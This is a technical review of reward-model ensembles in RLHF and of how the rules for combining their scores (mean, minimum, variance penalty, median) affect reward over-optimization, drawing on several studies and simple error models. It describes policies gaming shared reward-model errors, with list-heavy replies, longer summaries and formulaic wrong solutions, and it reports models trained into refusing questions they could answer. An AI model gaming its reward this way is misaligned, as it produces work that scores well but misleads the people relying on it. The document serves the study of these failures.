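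Increasing the ensemble from three reward models to four noticeably improved the results, while a fifth usually added little. A reward model's accuracy on held-out data didn't predict how well it resisted over-optimization, so a developer can't replace the ensemble with its most accurate member. In one best-of-n comparison, the member with the highest validation loss was not over-optimized, while some members with lower losses were.

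In the sample responses, the cautious rules that earned a higher gold reward made a small policy less repetitive but not accurate. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a PPO policy trained on a single reward model wrote a long answer that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty repeated themselves less, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other put it 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown.

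### Human labels and different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preference data and varied the pretraining of the reward models, which Coste and colleagues had held fixed. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, each with a different random seed that set its starting weights and sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task. This let them compare pretrain ensembles, whose five members have different pretraining seeds, with fine-tune ensembles, whose five members share one pretrained model.

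The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), replying as a helpful assistant (Helpfulness), and writing news summaries that the source text supports (XSum/NLI). Eisenstein and colleagues judged the results with a larger T5 model, fine-tuned on the same data as the reward models. They also prompted a separate language model, PaLM 2, to compare responses.

One experiment on TL;DR measured how much a reward model overrates the responses it selects. A 3-billion-parameter reward model gave an average response a score of 0.67 and its highest-scoring response out of 64 a score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed scored those selected responses 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. So 11% of the apparent gain disappeared when the second model differed only in fine-tuning, and 24% when it also differed in pretraining. Reward models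 that share pretraining share many of their errors, so an ensemble of them is less diverse than it looks.

The next table gives best-of-n results for the largest reward models, with 64 responses per prompt on TL;DR and 32 on Helpfulness. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which the larger T5 model preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy.

| Rule | TL;DR, fine-tune ensemble | TL;DR, pretrain ensemble | Helpfulness, fine-tune ensemble | Helpfulness, pretrain ensemble |
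|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Single reward model | 85.3 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 77.9 |

On TL;DR, every rule did better with a pretrain ensemble than any rule did with a fine-tune ensemble. On Helpfulness, the choice of rule mattered about as much as the pretraining. The mean of a fine-tune ensemble (80.5%) beat every other rule applied to a pretrain ensemble.

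The mean gave the highest average reward, as scored by the larger T5 model, in nine of twelve comparisons across two tasks, three reward model sizes and two kinds of ensemble. On Helpfulness, the mean came first and the minimum last in all six comparisons, and with fine-tune ensembles the minimum barely beat a single reward model. The three comparisons that the mean did not win were on TL;DR with reward models of 220 or 770 million parameters, where the minimum came first or tied for first. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem in that setting.

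Hahami and colleagues attribute the minimum's poor results to ensembles that are too small or whose members are too alike, since the minimum uses only one score. The best-of-n results don't fit the explanation that members are too alike. In five of the six combinations of task and size, the minimum did worse relative to the mean in the pretrain ensemble, whose members are less alike. A more likely problem is that the lowest score is more often an outlier when members differ more, and a mistaken low score can rule out a good response.

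For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each of several KL penalty strengths. Over-optimization was worst with the smallest reward models. The table gives the larger T5 model's reward for policies trained with these small models, at the two weakest KL penalties used for each task. The published tables of these results don't include the minimum.

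| Reward used in training | Helpfulness, penalty 0.05 | Helpfulness, penalty 0.025 | TL;DR, penalty 0.03 | TL;DR, penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 | −0.39 | −1.19 |
| Fine-tune ensemble, median | 1.45 | 0.15 | −0.51 | −1.94 |
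| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 | −0.25 | −0.96 |
| Pretrain ensemble, median | 1.66 | 1.17 | −0.32 | −0.87 |

Weakening the penalty lowered the reward in every row, so every ensemble over-optimized. The pretrain ensembles lost much less reward than the fine-tune ensembles. On both tasks, at the weakest penalty, subtracting the standard deviation helped the fine-tune ensembles slightly but hurt the pretrain ensembles.

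That pattern reversed with the largest reward models. At a penalty of 0.01, subtracting the standard deviation lowered the fine-tune ensemble's reward from 2.56 to 2.48 on Helpfulness and from 2.36 to 2.17 on TL;DR. In the pretrain ensembles it raised the reward slightly, from 2.65 to 2.69 and from 2.37 to 2.40. These results don't support a stable ranking of the rules, but they do support using an ensemble, since a single reward model reached only 2.25 and 1.73 under the same conditions.

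PaLM 2 evaluated only the policies trained with the largest reward models. Its evaluations also favoured the ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more over-optimization than the larger T5 model's did. An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models can overrate some of the same responses, so the figures in both tables are probably too favourable.

### Errors that every member makes

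Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained policies had drifted far from both the starting policy and the preference data. They found five that the ensembles didn't prevent:

- On Helpfulness, about half of the replies became lists. In the preference data only about 8% of replies were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected replies.
- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
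- The same summaries copied more from the post. The longest passage shared with the original also doubled.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers, which made them less specific and harder to contradict.

All the members may give a list-heavy reply similarly high scores. The minimum is then high and the variance low, so neither rule discourages the policy from producing more lists. Eisenstein and colleagues measured the drift only for ensembles combined with the mean, so they didn't directly test whether the minimum would have slowed it. It might have done so for lists, because only three of the five members produced a policy with about 50% lists when used alone. It is less likely to have helped with the short news summaries, because every member rewarded them.

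Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but underestimate it far from that data. Optimization moves the policy away from the data, to where all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The XSum/NLI results fit this explanation, since all the reward models there gave higher scores to shorter outputs and both kinds of ensemble brought only small gains.

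### Why the two studies disagree

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that ensembles beat single reward models and that the rules differ by only a few points in best-of-n. They disagree about whether the cautious rules can practically eliminate over-optimization and whether the mean is the weakest choice. Several differences between their experiments could explain this.

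One difference is that Coste and colleagues added errors by flipping labels at random, which doesn't teach reward models to favour any particular feature. Human preferences contain consistent biases, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every member of an ensemble can learn and exaggerate them. The random noise also made Coste and colleagues' ensemble members disagree more from the start, which gave the variance penalty a stronger signal.

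The studies also used different evaluators. Coste and colleagues used the gold model both to produce the labels and to judge the results, so any quirk of the gold model counted as quality. If it had scored lists too highly, a policy that wrote only lists would have looked successful. Eisenstein and colleagues' T5 evaluator has a milder form of this problem, but their PaLM 2 evaluator was not trained on the preference data.

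In the best-of-n experiments, Coste and colleagues optimized harder against the mean than Eisenstein and colleagues did. Coste and colleagues used 12,500 responses, which gives a KL bound of 8.4, while Eisenstein and colleagues used 64 on TL;DR and 32 on Helpfulness, which give bounds of 3.2 and 2.5. Eisenstein and colleagues may have stopped too early to see the mean fail. In reinforcement learning, they probably optimized harder than Coste and colleagues. They trained each policy roughly to convergence, which gave it time to find errors that the whole ensemble shared, while Coste and colleagues recorded the gold reward at successive points within one run. However, Coste and colleagues extended some runs to 10,000 steps, and the ensembles stayed stable with a KL penalty of 0.01.

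The size and variety of the reward models also matter. Most of Coste and colleagues' reward models had 44 million parameters, a fifth as many as the smallest in Eisenstein and colleagues' study, and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that cautious rules had a slight advantage with their smaller models on TL;DR. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the variance penalty still beat the mean in PPO when Coste and colleagues used reward models with 1.3 billion parameters.

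Neither study changed these conditions one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The evaluator is the most important difference for a developer. If the evaluator also produced the training labels, an experiment can show that a rule eliminated over-optimization but reveal little about errors in the labels.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models take five times the memory of one, and during reinforcement learning they all have to score every response. Several groups therefore looked for ensembles that need less memory and computation, and their experiments add some evidence about the rules for combining scores.

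*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three designs for a reward model ensemble, each with three members based on a language model with 7 billion parameters. The first design used separate models. The second used one shared model with three small output layers (heads). The third also gave each member a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that slightly adjusts the shared model. This keeps most of the saving from sharing one model but lets the members differ more than in the second design.

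Zhang and colleagues selected from up to 200 responses in best-of-n and also trained policies with PPO. GPT-4 judged the results against responses from an older OpenAI model. All the ensembles beat a single reward model. Separate models and adapters did best in best-of-n, and adapters did best in PPO, where three separate models wouldn't fit in memory. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, the policy trained with adapters scored 4.35 and the one trained with shared heads scored 4.20, with standard errors of about 0.1. The rules of taking the mean and taking the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation performed about equally well.

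*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports more encouraging results for shared heads. It compares the lowest score from three heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter model with the lowest score from three separate models. The policy also had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. Over 15 epochs of PPO with a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell, as usual. Both ensembles avoided most of the fall and reached similar gold rewards. The shared-head model needed one epoch of training, while each separate model needed three.

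This is good evidence that sharing most of the network can preserve an ensemble's benefit, but it doesn't show that the minimum is the best rule, because Ahmed and colleagues used the minimum for both ensembles in their main comparison. They chose it based on earlier work. They also limited the ensemble to three members, writing that earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth, although Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gap between three and four.

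Given Eisenstein and colleagues' results, shared heads have a weakness because they all use the same internal representation of a response. If that representation leaves out whether a source is real, no head can detect a fabricated one, and a cautious rule has no low score to use.

Weight averaging goes further and leaves only one reward model to run. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues proposed it in *WARM* (2024). Instead of averaging the scores of several fine-tuned models, the developer averages their weights:

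φ = (φ₁ + … + φₖ) / k,

where φᵢ stands for all the weights of reward model i. Scoring a response with the averaged model costs no more than with a single one. But the averaged model gives only one score, so the developer can no longer take a minimum or measure disagreement. Weight averaging is therefore an alternative to the mean and can't replace the cautious rules. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this line of work has covered only models with the same pretraining, which leaves out the source of variety that helped most in their experiments.

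### Between the mean and the minimum

One mistaken score may cause the minimum to reject a good response or the mean to accept a bad one. Some researchers have tried to get the benefits of both.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, maximize a weighted sum of ordinary and worst-case performance:

λ · (performance under a nominal reward) + (1 − λ) · (performance under the least favourable reward model).

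The nominal reward is meant as the best single guess at the true reward. The reward model has several heads, each of which outputs a score and an estimate of its own uncertainty, and the nominal reward for each response is the score from the least uncertain head. The objective is therefore not a blend of the mean and the minimum, though it has a similar purpose.

The worst-case part also differs from the minimum rule as Coste and colleagues used it. Yan and colleagues' formula averages each reward model's scores over all the policy's responses, then takes the lowest average. Suppose one model gives two responses 1 and 3, while another gives them 3 and 1. The minimum rule scores both responses 1, for an average of 1. Each model's average is 2, so the worst case in the formula is 2. This version is less cautious because a model's high scores for some responses can offset its low scores for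 others.

Yan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy problem of eight prompts and eight responses, with one correct response per prompt. An ideal annotator provides two comparisons per prompt. This is too little data for a single reward model to learn accurate scores, and PPO settles on the wrong responses for some prompts. After adding three reward models with different seeds and setting λ to 0.4, PPO finds the correct response for every prompt. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they report better benchmark results and more stable long training runs than with standard training. They argue that if errors are unavoidable, it is safer in the long run to score responses too low than too high.

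Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, replaced the ensemble with one reward model that predicts a range of scores. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness or safety, it estimates 19 quantiles, from the 5% to the 95% level. A small network then weights the attributes according to the prompt, which gives 19 quantiles for the overall reward. Hahami and colleagues describe the method as optimizing the lower quantiles, but the reward in Dorka's training run was

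the average of −exp(−λr) over all 19 quantiles r.

Low quantiles have the most influence on this average because the exponential grows quickly as r falls. With λ = 1/β, the formula ranks responses as the soft minimum does, since one is an increasing function of the other. As a training reward, however, Dorka's version makes the differences between bad responses larger and those between good ones smaller than the soft minimum does, so a policy gains more by avoiding a terrible response than by improving a decent one.

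Dorka intended the spread of scores to represent how much people's opinions of a response differ, rather than the reward model's uncertainty about its own prediction. A low 5% quantile suggests that some people would dislike the response. It doesn't independently check whether the reward model is mistaken, and all the quantiles depend on the same frozen 8-billion-parameter model.

Dorka trained one policy on the expected reward and another on the cautious formula. The two policies reached similar expected rewards, but the cautious policy ended with higher estimates for the quantiles from 5% to 25%. This shows that a policy can learn to raise the lower quantiles with little loss in the average. However, the estimates came from the same reward model that trained both policies, so determining whether either policy over-optimized would require an independent evaluator.

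Researchers have also extended the minimum to training without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy learns directly from the comparisons. The trained policy implies a reward for each response, equal to β times the logarithm of how much more likely training has made the response. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes an ensemble of such policies, each trained on part of the data. For each prompt, the method centers each policy's implied rewards by subtracting their average over responses in the rest of the data. It then uses the lowest centered reward in the ensemble. Without centering, the minimum would depend on the arbitrary starting point of each policy's rewards.

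### Repeated rounds of training

Coste and colleagues trained their reward models only once and left open whether ensembles would help as much when a developer keeps collecting new feedback. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this question in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using four rounds of training. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and a new reward model was trained on the labels. PPO then trained a policy for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million.

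After several rounds, the developer has several reward models. Wolf and colleagues compared using only the newest, taking the mean or the minimum of all their scores, and averaging their weights. They also trained a single reward model on the comparisons from every round.

Pooling the data worked best. With 70-million-parameter reward models, the mean and the weight average were no better than the newest model alone, and they differed from each other only at intermediate distances from the starting policy. With 160-million-parameter models, the mean and the minimum improved substantially and came close to the pooled-data result by the fourth round. Wolf and colleagues do not single out either of these two rules as better.

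The reward models in this ensemble differ more than those in Coste and colleagues' study because each was trained on responses from a different policy. But the first reward model was not trained on anything like the fourth policy's responses, so its scores for them may be unreliable. Under the minimum rule, a good response can still get a low combined score because one outdated model scored it low.

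New labels reduced over-optimization more than any way of combining the old models. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero at that distance for every method of pooling or sampling the data, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. New labels cover the responses that the current policy produces, so they can correct a mistake that all the existing reward models share. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy instead of restarting, an over-optimized policy often failed to recover even with a better reward model.

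### Larger models

These comparisons of rules used small models by current standards. The reward models had at most 160 million parameters in Wolf and colleagues' study, 1.3 billion in Coste and colleagues', 3 billion in Eisenstein and colleagues' and 7 billion in Zhang and colleagues'. Afrin and Shihab used five judges from three model families in a more recent audit, but they studied how search exploits the errors that remain after averaging and don't claim that the mean is the best rule.

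Larger reward models tend to over-optimize less, which could make the choice of rule less important. But their scores don't necessarily agree more on the responses that optimization selects. In Eisenstein and colleagues' TL;DR experiment, 20% of a 220-million-parameter reward model's apparent best-of-64 gain disappeared when differently pretrained judges scored the responses. The share was 26% at 770 million parameters and 24% at 3 billion.

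The approach that worked best in that study is also the hardest to scale. A large company can afford to pretrain five small T5 models, but pretraining five copies of a leading language model just to score responses would be extremely expensive. A developer could instead build reward models on existing language models from different families. These would differ in architecture and training data as well as seed, but they may still share errors because models from different companies often learn from much of the same public text.

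## What kinds of reward model error can each rule remove?

Reward models make several kinds of error, and each aggregation rule removes only some of them. If the models' scores have small, independent errors, the mean removes the most error. If one model occasionally overrates a response by a wide margin, the minimum and the median remove more error than the mean. If all the models make the same mistake, every rule passes it on to the policy. Measurements suggest that language models share a large part of their errors.

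### Independent noise

Suppose five reward models each score a response as its true quality plus the model's own error. Across responses, quality and each model's error both have a variance of 1, and the errors are normally distributed and unrelated. A single model's score then has a correlation of 0.71 with quality.

Averaging five unrelated errors divides their variance by five, so the mean has an error variance of 0.2 and a correlation with quality of 1/√1.2, or 0.91. The lowest of the five errors has a variance of about 0.45, so the minimum has a correlation of 1/√1.45, or 0.83. Given two random responses, a single model would pick the better one 75% of the time, the mean 87% and the minimum about 81%.

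The minimum is also 1.16 points too low on average, because the lowest of five errors is usually negative. This bias doesn't affect comparisons between responses, since it lowers all their scores by the same average amount, but the extra noise does. The minimum of five models has only slightly less error variance than the mean of two. The gap between the minimum and the mean narrows slowly as best-of-n draws more responses, because error can produce a very high minimum only if all five models overrate the same response.

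The bias cancels only when the models are equally noisy on every response. If their errors on one response have twice the usual standard deviation, its minimum score is 2.33 points too low instead of 1.16. The minimum therefore penalizes responses that the models can't score reliably, even good ones.

### One model overrates a response

Suppose the five models give a response the same score, except that a flaw in one of them adds 10 points. The mean rises by 2, and the minimum doesn't rise at all. The soft minimum with β = 1 rises by 0.22, and would rise by almost exactly the same amount if the flaw added a thousand points. With a variance penalty weighted at 0.5, the combined score falls by 6, because the variance goes from 0 to 16 and the penalty subtracts 8 points while the mean adds only 2.

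Errors like this can matter even if they are rare in ordinary responses, because best-of-n and training both favour high scores. Suppose each of the five models overrates one response in a thousand by 10 points, and each does so on different responses. A search over 12,500 responses, the most that Coste and colleagues used, would include about 62 overrated responses. With the noise from the earlier example, one of the 62 would have the highest mean more often than not. Overrating would raise the minimum in the same way only if all five models overrated the same response.

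The minimum has the opposite weakness. If one of five models takes 10 points off a good response, the mean falls by 2 but the minimum falls by 10. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes a common way this happens. When a language model judge returns badly formatted output, the program that reads it may record a zero for every quality. Across 13 judges, this happened 3.4% of the time on one dataset. If five judges each failed at that rate independently, the minimum would be zero for 16% of responses.

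Acharya and colleagues recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. With one score per judge, it is the ordinary median. If fewer than half of the judges fail, their scores can shift the geometric median only by a limited amount, however extreme they are, while a single bad score can shift the mean by any amount. They tested both rules by replacing up to half of the scores with various kinds of bad score. The geometric median was more accurate whenever the bad scores were biased, and the mean was more accurate when they added only ordinary noise. They measured accuracy on fixed responses and did not train a policy against either rule.

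### All the models make the same mistake

If all five models add 10 points to a response's score, the mean, median, minimum and maximum all rise by 10. The differences between the models' scores stay the same, so the variance penalty doesn't change. Eisenstein and colleagues' T5 reward models shared this kind of error when they all gave higher scores to shorter news summaries.

The table compares the three kinds of error. The last two columns start from five identical scores.

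| Rule | Correlation with quality under independent noise | Change if one model adds 10 | Change if all five add 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.91 | +2 | +10 |
| Median | 0.88 | 0 | +10 |
| Average of the lowest two | 0.88 | 0 | +10 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.88 | −6 | +10 |
| Minimum | 0.83 | 0 | +10 |
| Maximum | 0.83 | +10 | +10 |

The median and the average of the lowest two resist a single overrating model and lose little accuracy to noise, so they seem like good compromises. However, the median did worse than the mean in Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n tests with their largest reward models, as we would expect if independent noise was a bigger problem there than overrating by one model. In Coste and colleagues' tests with noisy labels, the minimum held up better than the mean, which fits the opposite case, where overrating by one model is the bigger problem.

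### The effective number of judges

Real errors are usually partly shared. Afrin and Shihab summarize this with ρ, the average correlation between two judges' errors on the same response. If there are J judges and each has an error variance of σ², the mean of their scores has an error variance of

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

Adding judges shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second term grows towards ρ. Dividing σ² by the whole expression gives the effective number of judges,

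J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which is how many independent judges would have an equally accurate mean. With ρ = 0.5, five judges are worth 5/3, or 1.67, independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2.

The next table again uses five judges. It assumes that quality and each judge's error both have a variance of 1, and that each error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part.

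| ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected variance among the scores | Effective number of judges | Correlation with quality: mean | Correlation with quality: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

As the judges share more of their error, the choice of rule matters less. At ρ = 0.5 most of the minimum's disadvantage is gone, and at ρ = 0.9 the two rules perform almost the same. This could help explain why the rules often differed by only a few points in experiments.

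The second and third columns always add up to 1, so among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the ones that disagree less have more error left in their mean. A developer who sees reward models start to agree can't conclude that the ensemble has improved, because the models may have become more accurate or just more alike.

### How search increases the remaining error

Best-of-n doesn't pick a response at random, so its score is likely to contain more error than an average response's score. Suppose it selects from K responses by their mean score. Afrin and Shihab prove that the selected response's score overstates its quality by at most

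√(2v · log K)

on average, apart from any offset that applies to every response to the prompt. For normally distributed errors, v is the error variance of the mean.

The proof starts from the fact that the selected response's error can't be larger than the largest of the K errors. For any positive number λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of λ times each of the K errors. Taking averages and then logarithms shows that the average of the largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. Choosing λ = √(2 log K / v) minimizes this bound and gives the formula.

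For five judges with ρ = 0.5, the bound is 1.8 points for 16 responses and 3.4 for 12,500. For five independent judges, the bounds are 1.1 and 1.9. With 12,500 responses, removing the correlation would therefore lower the bound about as much as cutting the search to 16 responses.

The same theorem shows that the average loss in quality from searching with the judges' mean instead of the true quality is at most twice the first bound. This limit is very loose, as the average loss never exceeded 12% of it in Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 combinations of judges, correlations and search sizes.

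The theorem covers the mean and other fixed weightings, but not the minimum. It assumes that very large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance v, which rules out the rare 10-point flaw unless v is large enough to allow for it. If the search adapts to earlier scores, this assumption must still hold after each step. It may fail in reinforcement learning, where the policy can move towards responses that the judges score inaccurately.

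### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Suppose five judges all give replies with lists 3 points more than similar replies without them. The scores would be the same whether lists really make a reply 3 points better or make no difference and all five judges overrate replies with lists by 3 points.

Afrin and Shihab turn this into a general proof. They take any function h of the response that averages zero, add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error. Each judge's score is the sum of quality and error, so no score changes, and neither does any mean, minimum or measure of disagreement. Therefore, no calculation on the judges' scores alone can determine how much error they share. Determining that requires either outside evidence about quality or further assumptions about the errors.

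A developer could use a stronger judge as that evidence, but the judge's own errors would look like errors that the whole panel shares. If the judge's errors are independent of the panel's and have variance τ², they add τ² to the apparent variance of the shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that using two outside measures can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. The developer calculates the panel's errors separately against each measure, then takes the covariance between the two sets of results. In a simulation where the true error variance was 0.625, the estimate from one outside measure reached 1.63 as its noise increased, while the estimate from two measures stayed at about 0.62.

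Finding two suitable measures is harder in practice. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models that were not in the panel and came from different families. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the models must be a poor guide to quality on open-ended prompts.

### An audit of five judges

Afrin and Shihab also compared aggregation rules on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems whose answers a program can check. A model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 candidate answers to each problem, and five judges scored them. The researchers chose the settings for each rule on separate problems, then tested the rules on 120 new ones. At least one candidate was correct for 44 of those problems.

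The mean rule selected a correct answer for 12 of the 120 problems. The minimum, the uncertainty penalty and a rule that weighted judges by their error covariance each selected 13. The best single judge selected 9. With so few correct selections, the confidence intervals for the differences from the mean rule all included zero.

The rules differed more clearly in how much the selected answer's score overstated its quality. The best single judge overstated it by 0.10 more than the mean did (interval 0.07 to 0.14). Every alternative except covariance weighting did worse than the mean on this measure. The minimum selected one more correct answer than the mean but did not reduce the overstatement.

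The audit gives better evidence for using an ensemble than for any particular rule. Compared with the average single judge, the five-judge mean selected a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often and reduced score inflation by 0.11. But the audit covers one task, and only 3% of the generator's answers were correct. A stronger generator would give the rules many more chances to differ, and its mistakes might be more convincing to the judges.

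### More reward models

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging more reward models brings the best possible policy under a given KL penalty closer to the one that the true reward would have produced. As the number of reward models n grows, the difference in true reward between the two policies shrinks at a rate of 1/√n or faster, so quadrupling the number of models halves the upper bound on that difference.

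The proof assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one distribution, such as separate training runs, that their scores are bounded, and that they are right on average for every response. If training runs overrate lists by 3 points on average, the last assumption fails, and the mean score for a list converges to its true reward plus 3 points. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave this kind of systematic bias to future work.

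Their theorem explains why an ensemble can help with noise from training, but it doesn't guarantee protection against mistakes the ensemble's members share. They also show that the effect of a reward error on the policy grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. A shared error that hardly matters under a strong penalty can therefore do much more damage under a weak one.

### How alike are today's judges?

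Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

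In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with capability in 130 models. They also asked nine language models to judge free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a much larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the small Qwen model got 41% right on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model got 51%.

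*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven families. Each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each example, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number was 9/(1 + 8 · 0.391), or 2.18. At that correlation, a panel of any size would have an effective number below about 2.6.

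The majority vote of all nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. This may be partly because people also disagreed about many of the examples, but the effective number of independent judges rose only to 2.67 on examples where at least 80% of people chose the same label. It was 1.99 in a test where the judges compared pairs of chatbot responses, which is closer to what a reward model does.

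Kohli tried two alternatives to a simple majority vote: weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating each judge's error rates from the votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a similar result for 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model.

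Larger panels don't solve the problem either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges had an effective number of only 1.97 to 2.23 on three sets of language questions. The number depends on what the developer wants to measure. The same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people when measured by how well their votes matched the full range of human opinion.

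Afrin and Shihab's own measurements on continuous scores suggest the same thing, with an effective number of about 1.5 for four reward models from three families. They measured the errors against a single outside reward model, whose noise may have made the four models' errors look more alike than they were.

### Training against judges that share errors

These studies tested judges on fixed questions. Two others trained policies against judges that share errors.

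In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K without giving it the correct answers. An evaluator was given each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". In the basic version, the model evaluated its own solutions, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, and often repeated the answer or described it as the only logical conclusion.

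The next experiment used four evaluators, the model itself and three fixed models from other families, and averaged their rewards. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found solutions that most of the evaluators accepted even though the answers were wrong.

Rentschler and Roberts did not test the minimum, but their average was already fairly cautious because it used logarithms. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of 0.31, compared with 0.75 for the ordinary average. One dissenting evaluator could therefore lower the reward substantially. The minimum might have delayed the collapse, but it would not have prevented one caused by solutions that all four evaluators accepted.

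Shared errors can also make a policy too cautious. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Language model judges supplied the reward, and the researchers made them strict enough that guessing had no advantage over abstaining. The judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. When one of the four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too.

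A majority vote of five judges, which is the median of their pass-or-fail verdicts, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about former states. The two trained models then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known before training. The refusals didn't mean that the models had forgotten the capitals. In separate runs with single judges, models gave the right capital for at least 90% of the questions they had refused once the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". Taking the minimum would not have helped, because it rejects every answer that at least one judge rejects.

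Yue and Vance also found that the effect of a judge's errors depends on their pattern. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer to one question, the model memorized that answer but seldom repeated the mistake on new questions. The model learned to refuse a whole kind of question when the judge rejected correct answers to questions of that kind. A consistent bias can therefore do more harm than a larger number of scattered mistakes.

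### Choosing the members of an ensemble

Choosing judges from different companies, as developers often do, isn't enough to make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93, probably because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard examples.

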